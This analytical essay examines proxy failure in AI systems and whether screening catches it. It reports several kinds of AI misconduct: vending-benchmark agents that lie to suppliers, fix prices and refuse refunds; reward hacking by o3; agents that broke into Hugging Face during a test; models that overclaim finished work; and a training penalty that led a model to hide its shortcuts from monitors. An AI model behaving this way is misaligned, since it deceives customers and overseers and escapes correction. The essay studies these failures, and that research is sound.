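The agents also had to pay for the tokens they used, so thinking cost them money. At first they weighed refund requests carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without any review. An agent that stops reading complaints knows less about its customers. Pursuing a proxy can therefore leave a system ignorant of the target, even if it could easily understand the complaints it ignores.

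### Strong models that behaved better

The most successful models are not consistently the worst offenders, which suggests that better understanding alone does not produce misconduct. The balances in the table are averages from the solo test, while the descriptions of conduct also cover the Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
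| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, joined or proposed cartels, ignored refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
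| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceived suppliers, lied about a refund, tried to fix prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Small gaps between these averages mean little, because each average comes from only five or six runs, and Andon Labs puts the uncertainty for Opus 5 at plus or minus $2,094. GPT-6 Astra behaved honestly and made the most money, and its lead is harder to dismiss.

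Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives a useful rule for telling lies from mistakes. Models often misremember prices, so a false statement counts as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude's invented payment account in 2025 probably would not have met that standard. Opus 5.5 met it when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were its previous distributor's prices.

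The same model considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An overseer who tested only for price-fixing would have thought it honest. The partly click-driven news system in the worked example posed the same problem because it rejected clickbait but not tampering.

Two other Claude models earned less than Opus 4.7, in different ways. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the recent deceptive behavior in Opus 4.8, apart from some price-fixing, but the model judged suppliers poorly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". From Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 alone, one might conclude that honesty and gullibility go together.

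The other model, Fable 5, was both less honest than Opus 4.8 and less profitable than Opus 4.7. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then, in the same run, reconsidered it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it.

Astra, Opus 5 and Fable 5 all seem to understand suppliers and rivals well enough to deceive them. Whether they did so probably depended more on what their training rewarded, and in which situations, than on how much they knew. Better understanding makes a lie about a competitor's prices possible and more convincing, but it does not cause a system to tell one.

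### What else changed between 2025 and 2026

The tests changed between years, so differences in results may not come from the models alone. Vending-Bench 2 added hostile suppliers, harder negotiation and customers who ask for refunds. These changes gave agents more reasons to be dishonest, so a model that looked honest in the 2025 simulation might have had little to gain from lying. The new version also has better note-taking tools, which would raise earnings without any change in the model. Project Vend differs from both simulations because its customers were real people who spent months trying to trick the shopkeeper.

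The instructions matter too. An agent told that only its bank balance counts may reasonably take this as permission to ignore everything else. In the Arena, agents could report problems to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply, that management might or might not act on it. TechRepublic also describes another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model. The instruction didn't teach the models anything new about coercion, so the improvement came from changing what they were trying to do.

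Many of the models also knew or suspected that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If a model believes that nobody will be hurt, its refusal to pay is weaker evidence of how it would treat real customers. The same suspicion sometimes improved behavior. Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement as "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks that its restraint came from fear of consequences. The older Sonnet 4.5 had instead appealed to ethics and integrity.

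A model that recognizes a test knows more about its overseers and how they measure it, which is a kind of world model. In the newest result, this did not help Claude Fable 5.2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it came twelfth in November on a vending-machine benchmark. It knew it was being tested and remembered details from the benchmark's paper, such as that each product has a price sensitivity. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures, but it placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices.

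None of these agents is yet an expert at business. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times Astra's result. Real markets are harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own businesses and run them in the real world. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales by early December 2026 and was down $503. It is still unknown how honest such agents would be if they had expert skill and real customers.

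### A better optimizer or a better measure?

Two experiments from 2022 used far weaker systems but controlled the conditions more tightly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agents controlled traffic, set Covid policy, managed blood sugar or played an Atari game. They trained on a flawed reward, while the researchers tracked a second reward closer to the real goal. The researchers then made the agents more capable, for instance by enlarging their networks or training them longer.

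More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joins a highway. The real goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, while larger ones learned to hold cars back on the side road, which kept the highway moving fast but left those drivers stuck. In some tasks, the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability, so tests on slightly weaker agents would have given little warning.

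These agents got better at optimizing the metric without gaining any obvious understanding of commuters, and the reward stayed the same throughout. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) improved the measure instead. They worked with reward models, networks trained on examples to score a language model's answers. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

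The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the optimization consisted of generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the best score, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The number *α* reflects how useful the measure is at the start, and *β* how quickly it goes wrong under pressure. The best result comes at *d* = *α*/2*β*. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, that is *d* = 2.5, which takes a choice among about 1,400 answers and gives a gain of 1.25. Choosing among more answers than that makes things worse. If a better measure halves *β*, the gain at the same point is about 1.9 and still rising.

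Larger reward models reduced over-optimization, and so did training them on more data. Gao and colleagues also tried a larger language model as the optimizer. It gave better answers from the start, so it gained less from optimization, but it over-optimized about as much as the smaller one. This looks less alarming than the traffic result, perhaps because the language models had fewer ways to find a completely different strategy. The experiment measured agreement with the gold model and not with people, whose judgment also has faults.

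A better-informed optimizer and a better-informed measure can thus have opposite effects, even if the same advance in AI makes both possible. Opus 5 was a far better optimizer than the shopkeepers of 2025, but it was still measured by its bank balance, which is higher when a refund is refused. Andon Labs could correct the measure by penalizing agents for not paying refunds they owed, much as the news company penalized clickbait. Somebody would have to decide which refunds were owed, and a model that understands complaints well could make many of those decisions. Agents would then look for complaints that the judging model gets wrong, which is the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

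More recent models show that an optimizer can understand the target and still optimize the proxy. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make programs run faster, the model sometimes interfered with the timing or took the answer from the scoring software. When METR then asked ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, o3 answered no every time.

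The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a larger failure of the same type. METR concluded in August that OpenAI's agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. This proxy failure required a great deal of digital skill, since a system with a poor grasp of computer networks could not have broken in.

OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to build a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. This result fits Astra's honesty in the vending tests and is further evidence that developers can improve a model's conduct and abilities together. But OpenAI knew what to look for after the incident, and passing a test for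 one kind of overreach does not rule out others, as Opus 5.5's lies to suppliers show.

### World models as part of a safe design

Some researchers agree with the skeptics that today's AI lacks a trustworthy world model, and conclude that a safe design should include one. The fullest early proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the AI will meet the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it will.

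For a controller in an electricity grid, the world model could include the physics of the lines and the behavior of the protective switches. The specification might require that no hospital lose power for more than a minute. The coding agent in the earlier example could then loosen the safety thresholds only with a proof that the change would meet this requirement. Better understanding of the grid would make this design safer, because a better world model would cover more of the ways a change could go wrong.

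Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, went on to propose a system that relies less on formal proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the available data and weighs them by plausibility. Another uses those theories to answer questions and gives probabilities with its answers. The system is meant to explain the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

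Considering several theories matters when the data do not settle a question. Suppose a news site wants to promote an exaggerated health story. Under one theory, which has a 90% probability, the chance of serious harm to readers is 1%. Under a rival theory, which has a 10% probability, it is 60%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. If the limit is 5%, a guardrail that averages over both theories blocks the story, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would let it through. Much of the safety here comes from accurately estimating the uncertainty in the system's own world model, which poorly grounded systems tend to do badly.

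Both designs assume that the component that knows the consequences gains nothing when a metric rises. The agent that proposes actions may still care only about profit, as long as it can't get around the check. In the vending business, such a guardrail could compare Opus 5.5's email with the prices Opus 5.5 had actually paid and hold the email back. If the guardrail earned a share of the profit, its better understanding would be no more reassuring than Opus 5's knowledge of the Sherman Act. Bengio and colleagues therefore put a lot of effort into how to train a predictor that doesn't develop goals. It is uncertain whether this will work at the scale of the strongest current models.

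Even a guardrail without goals can fail if an agent keeps searching for a plan it will approve. If the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Like Gao and colleagues' reward model, the guardrail is then being optimized against, so it has to improve as the agent does. Limiting the number of attempts or treating repeated refusals as a warning also helps.

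People also have to tell both systems what counts as harm. This is easier than writing down everything they value, because a safety limit can leave most choices open. But slow social harms, such as a loss of trust in the police, are still difficult to define, so a city would be tempted to set its limit on recorded crime instead. A proof that a patrol scheme meets that limit would remain valid even if residents stopped reporting crimes.

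## Would anyone give real power to a system that does not understand?

Most organizations try a new tool on small jobs first and extend its use only if it does well. A city is unlikely to let software run its police patrols if the same software has already mishandled parking permits. If a lack of understanding shows up in the small jobs, a poorly grounded system never gets the big ones, and the proxy-failure story ends before the system has real power. Someone who argues this way can accept that such a system would do great damage if it had that power, and deny only that people would hand it over.

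### The screening argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They apply it to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They doubt that such a machine would ever get the power to do this. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. A system has to do well in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and one that lacks common sense "would fail these earlier tests".

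Narayanan and Kapoor also think that agents that learn by reinforcement to maximize a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. In a well-known example of such an agent, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to keep circling one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

They also have evidence that organizations are cautious. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the type of network behind today's language models. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, partly because, for safety, each round of driving could expand only so far on the last.

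The evidence supports the claim about ineffectiveness less well than the claim about caution. The shop that Claude ran at a loss in 2025 fits the claim, but several vending agents in 2026, which also had a single objective, were both profitable and dishonest. Those agents had learned a great deal from human text before anyone gave them the objective, so they are not quite what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but they are the kind of agent that companies now sell.

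### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

Critics of Christiano's Part I can point to a historical example of the screening argument. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to problems whose goals and limits are linear. He later used it to plan his own diet. He collected data on foods and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, among other things. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

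The critics think people usually try a new method on everything, find out where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. Computers can't calculate love or justice, but people did not stop caring about either when computers arrived. The critics think anyone who expects machine learning to turn out differently should explain why.

Dantzig's computer only gave advice, so he could read its answer before anyone drank any vinegar, and the experiment did no harm. A recommender or a trading program, by contrast, acts before anyone has looked at its choices. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Exchanges got new safeguards, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, but only after the crash.

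The vinegar was also obviously absurd. Suppose Dantzig had kept banning silly foods until the computer produced a menu that looked like ordinary dinners but lacked a vitamin that wasn't in his data. He would have been right to prefer this menu to the vinegar, but his corrections would have removed only the diets that looked wrong. The vitamin deficiency might have appeared months later as tiredness that he blamed on work.

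The same thing can happen when a city screens AI systems. Suppose it tries 100 of them on small jobs. Eighty fail visibly, fifteen do harm that the small jobs don't reveal, and five are sound. Rejecting the eighty raises the share of sound systems from 5% to 25%, but the city now trusts all twenty that remain, and fifteen of them have a hidden fault.

The critics also complain that Christiano's choice of weakness looks arbitrary. He builds his story on machine learning doing best at goals that are easy to measure. But machine learning has also needed huge amounts of data and has been weak at learning causes, and the critics suspect that someone could write a similar story about any of these limitations. One such story might involve an AI that is very capable in general but bad at modeling causes. They mean this as an objection, but in that story poor grounding would cause the harm.

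This has already happened on a small scale in hospitals. Epic, which makes patient-record software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, but it is useless for an early warning, which has to come before the doctor prescribes anything.

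The tool had a sensible aim, but it treated antibiotic prescriptions, which result from a diagnosis, as an early sign of the disease. A system with the same aim and a better model of why doctors prescribe antibiotics would have ignored that input, so poor grounding contributed to the failure. Validation did not reveal the mistake because the test records also contained the prescriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious users are slow to adopt complex models. The case may well slow adoption in the long run, but this tool was already producing alerts about real patients.

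### Good scores on the wrong test

Narayanan and Kapoor think GPT-4's reported top-10% score on the bar exam reveals very little about whether it could practice law. In their view, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work professionals do. They conclude that people overestimate AI. But an organization that promotes systems for doing well on easily measured tasks has the same problem, because it selects them by a proxy.

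American health systems used one prediction algorithm for years without noticing what was wrong with it, which counts against the possible reply that the best test of a tool is to use it on the job. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this commercial program, which chooses patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

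The program takes a patient's insurance claims from one year, predicts what their care will cost the next year, and uses that prediction as a measure of how much care they need. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the extra care automatically. Doctors considered the other patients above the 55th percentile for it.

The program predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. Because of this cost gap, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, they had an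 average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used of these programs, including this one, but judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Doctors, who could see the patients in person, also had a say in who joined. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors may have corrected so little partly because each of them sees one patient at a time, while the bias appears only in a comparison of thousands.

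The algorithm had no concept of need, but by the causal test, the fault lay in the choice of cost as its goal, made by people who lacked understanding. The algorithm's inputs included diagnoses and medications, so it had plenty of information about illness. Its cost predictions were already about right, so a model that understood illness perfectly but still had to predict cost would have given much the same scores.

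Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training new versions of the program in the same way but to predict different things. Of the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the program predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own national data and began working with the researchers on a better predictor. Outsiders can rarely do such a study, because companies seldom let them see an algorithm's inputs, goal and predictions together.

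### Power without promotion

The health algorithm influenced who got care even though nobody took it for an intelligent machine. Marcus's warning about mediocre AI in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) fits this case better than the image of a machine that is given power because it has proved capable. He defines mediocre AI as unreliable AI that is widely used anyway, and he considers both how many people use it and how much access it has to the world. He argues that the critical variable is "not intelligence but power", since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. When he wrote this, a startup called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, although such models were widely known to make things up.

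Most of Marcus's examples involve criminals or terrorists who misuse AI, so they are weak evidence about proxy failure. An investor's enthusiasm doesn't show that a hospital or a bank would have given Adept's models anything important to do. But Marcus is right that a system can have a large effect without making any large decisions. The screening argument treats software like an employee whose promotion a careful employer can refuse. Software can also gain influence by being widely used, as when hundreds of millions of people consult the same chatbot about small matters.

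OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a good test of how screening works in that situation. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users. The model also endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger lennxa in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later, according to FXStreet (2025).

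The cause was a familiar kind of proxy, a training reward that OpenAI had added based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company found that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces a statement in which the company admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

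OpenAI says that before the update's release, its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured it. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to let the evaluations and user trials overrule the testers' impressions. Those impressions were the only evidence not expressed as a number, though the testers probably understood the target best.

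The screening before release failed, even though the company had plenty of money and expert testers who sensed a problem. Defenders of the screening argument can point out that people noticed and ended the episode in three days, but they noticed only after the release.

The quick recovery also depended on the change being sudden. Users could compare the flattering model with the one they had used the week before, and only one company could have been responsible. If flattery had instead risen by 1% with each monthly update, it would have been 27% higher after two years. Users who could notice a 10% jump but not a 1% one would have missed every increase, and a user trial at each step might well have favored the newer version.

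### Work that looks right to everyone

In the GPT-4o case, at least some people felt that something was wrong. Some researchers worry more about failures that nobody senses, which could happen under the plan to let AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe. An AI might aim more to appear successful than to succeed. Or it might aim to succeed but not be capable enough, and produce mistaken work that looks right both to people and to the AI itself.

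Lack of ability may be harder to detect in an AI than corner-cutting. An AI that cuts corners will probably do so on easy tasks too, where people can catch it, while one that tries honestly but lacks the ability fails only on hard tasks, where few people can tell. If this is right, trying systems on small jobs first gives little protection against lack of ability, because small jobs are usually the ones that are easy to check. Developers might even make the problem harder to see by fixing the corner-cutting, since people would then have less reason to be suspicious.

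The best account of this in practice is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 long, difficult projects, they often skipped the harder parts, said they had finished, and listed what they had done in a way that implied the job was complete. He thought the models' ability to make their work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it well.

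Greenblatt found that using other AIs as reviewers helped, but some accepted work even when it cheated in a way he had told them to look for. Runs that cheated and exaggerated got less done but looked better, so the reviewers' scores sometimes had little to do with real progress. An organization that kept the systems with the best reviews could end up with the ones that got the least done.

His evidence is mostly about AI that doesn't really try, and he admits that he often couldn't tell this apart from a lack of ability. One clue was that when he asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. In another case, he asked an AI to show him some data it had prepared, and it presented a tidy sample without mentioning any problem. When he asked if it noticed any issues, it immediately saw that each question in the data gave away part of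 its own answer.

In both cases the model could recognize the fault, so the problem was partly that it hadn't looked for it or hadn't reported it. Asking directly is therefore an easy and useful check, but it would not reveal a fault if the AI believed its work was sound.

Greenblatt was describing his own experience on unusually hard tasks, and he expected ordinary programming work to go better. He also thought it about 70% likely that the problems he saw would shrink greatly within a year. Results from the newest models suggest that he was right. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Still, an agent with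 a hundred chances to cheat each day would cheat about once a day at Astra's rate and four times a day at Fable's.

Greenblatt also predicted that similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where human experts disagree and no program can check the answer. Gray Swan's results can't show whether this prediction is right, because a benchmark can count only the cheating its designers know how to recognize.

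### How a penalty can hide the problem

Developers can also find shortcuts by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

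Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them, leaving 11 unmentioned. If the total then rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and mentioned 80, leaving 46 unmentioned. An inspector who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a modest improvement, although the number of unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since shortcuts might have increased during training anyway. The model did not need to plan to deceive anyone, because leaving out a few words avoids the penalty and loses no reward, while giving up a shortcut can reduce its reward.

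Google's stated policy is to avoid training models directly against its monitors, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But an organization can end up selecting for hidden faults even without such training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to shut down a system that misbehaves and redesign it. The new version should be better if the designers understand why the old one misbehaved, but if they simply try new versions until the complaints stop, they may end up with one whose faults nobody can see. For example, if a city rejects every patrol program whose errors appear in the crime figures, any errors in the program it keeps will be ones that don't appear there.

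### What screening catches and what it misses

Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, people find out quickly and know whom to blame, so manufacturers have a strong reason to fix them. It is much harder to show that a social media feed caused someone's depression or a country's political division, and researchers still disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the market has arguably not made social media companies serve society well and that regulators have been slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media.

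They also consider slow social harms, such as the erosion of trust and the decline of the free press, far more important than a machine takeover. Their essay is therefore a strong reply to the paperclip maximizer story but a much weaker one to the early parts of Christiano's story, which describe slow harms like these. The cases in the table fit their comparison.

| Case | When the harm appeared | Who could see it | How easily people could trace it | What happened |
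|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantzig's diet | Before anyone ate it | Anyone | Easily | He dropped it |
| GPT-4o update | Within days | Ordinary users | Easily, to one update | OpenAI withdrew it after three days |
| Epic's sepsis tool | Once hospitals used it | Anyone who compared alerts with diagnoses | With patient records | The failure came to light during use |
| Google's training run | During training | Developers who compared reasoning with solutions | With a second run for comparison | Google found it in a small experiment |
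| Health algorithm | Gradually | Researchers with both cost and health records | Only with access to the program's goal and predictions | Researchers exposed it in 2019, using records from 2013 to 2015 |

Screening works best when harm comes quickly, looks wrong to ordinary people and has an obvious source. Much of what poorly grounded AI does badly fits this description, including most of the blunders in Claude's shop, which is a good reason to doubt any story in which a clumsy machine gains power while everyone watches. Screening works badly when harm is slow, is spread thinly over many people or has other possible explanations. If recorded burglaries fall because residents have stopped reporting them, a few officers may suspect the truth, but better locks or a stronger economy could also explain the fall.

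Screening for slow harms requires a second measure that nobody has used to choose or train the system, such as the yearly survey of crime victims mentioned earlier. The survey would become much less useful if a city picked patrol software by its results, for the same reason that the reasoning in Google's experiment became less informative. A suitable measure already existed for the health algorithm. The hospital in the study had records of its patients' costs and illnesses, but it had no obvious reason to compare the scores with the illnesses as long as the cost predictions were accurate.

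## Can these failures become catastrophic and permanent?

The algorithm that gave sick Black patients too little extra care did serious harm in many American health systems, but its manufacturer could correct it once researchers found the fault. How much harm a failure does, how far it spreads and how hard it is to reverse are separate matters. An explosion at a chemical plant can kill people but affect only one town. A bad spam filter can annoy a billion people until somebody updates it.

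An existential catastrophe is extreme in all three ways. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term for human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. No machine kills everyone in Part I of Christiano's story, so it is existential only if people get stuck in the world it describes. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) leaves open how bad that world would be, with outcomes ranging from people losing their power and slowly dying out to people living well because they kept correcting the proxies.

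A corrupted metric doesn't always leave people worse off. Clarke discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and decide promotions. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%, which is still a large improvement. Clarke thinks CompStat may nonetheless have made cities less safe than they would have been without it, because other successful reforms began at the same time and the pressure on officers harmed crime victims and people the police unfairly targeted.

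### Why poor grounding might limit the damage

Some critics of extinction scenarios think that training tends to produce AIs that cheat on the measure they are trained on, and that such AIs don't take over the world. Imagine a researcher who wants to breed mice that are good at mazes but can measure only how soon the cheese disappears. A mouse that squeezes through a gap in the wall reaches the cheese sooner than one that has learned the route, so the researcher breeds from the mouse that cheated. If the researcher blocks that gap, the mice find another.

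On this view, AI companies select their systems in much the same way, because a shortcut uses less computing power than real work and often looks just as good. The result is AI that is deceitful, flattering and lazy. It doesn't do what people want, but it has little reason to attempt a takeover, which would be difficult and very risky. An AI that tried to cut down every tree would soon cut down one in somebody's garden, and its owner would be sued and then choose a system with more modest aims. Lazy AI would also be little help to terrorists, who might ask it for a biological weapon and get an impressive report and a weapon that barely worked.

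This is a good argument against a fanatical machine, but it probably underestimates how much work an AI will do to cheat. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test worked. Even if the argument is right, AI could still do a great deal of harm short of extinction. If lazy and flattering systems ran government departments and much of the economy, every official figure could improve while the services behind them got worse.

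A weak world model would also make it harder for a system to defend its metric against correction. Clarke imagines a police AI that must minimize the number of complaints by the end of each day. It might better protect people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could do that, cut funding for research on better metrics, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

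Even a very capable system may waste much of its ability. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* describes a rough rule from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which a system's effective capability is its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this rule, a system with ten times a person's ability would achieve half as much as a fully coherent person if it applied only 5% of that ability coherently.

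### Do the errors cancel out?

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test whether AI errors are consistent or scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a district needs ten patrols. A program that always recommends 14 has a bias of 4, a squared error of 16 and an incoherence of 0. A program that recommends 6 or 14 with equal probability has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

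Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more scattered its errors were. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

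Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as inconsistent or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

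Critics soon challenged that prediction. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence measures what share of the errors is random, not how large or harmful the errors are. A very capable system that made only a few tiny errors, all random, would count as highly incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. In a reply, the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

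The finding about long reasoning may have another explanation too. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one, whichever model produces it, so the pattern may come from the questions. The models tested were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

These tasks had clear right answers, so training rewarded roughly what people wanted. None involved a seriously flawed metric, which limits what we can learn from the results about proxy failure. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training goal is wrong, it will cause most of the remaining error as models improve, because other sources of error will shrink toward zero. A capable system with a bad metric would then err in the same direction nearly every time.

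The direction of errors matters because averaging reduces scattered errors but leaves consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias did not change. If a program's answers have a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, averaging 32 of them cuts the mean squared error only from 13 to about 9.1.

The same arithmetic applies to a country. Suppose 100 cities of equal size use software that typically misjudges how many patrols they need by 10%, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the national total will typically be off by about 1%. But suppose every city also judges its software by reported crime, and this makes each program recommend 5% too few patrols. The national total will then be about 5% too low, however many cities take part.

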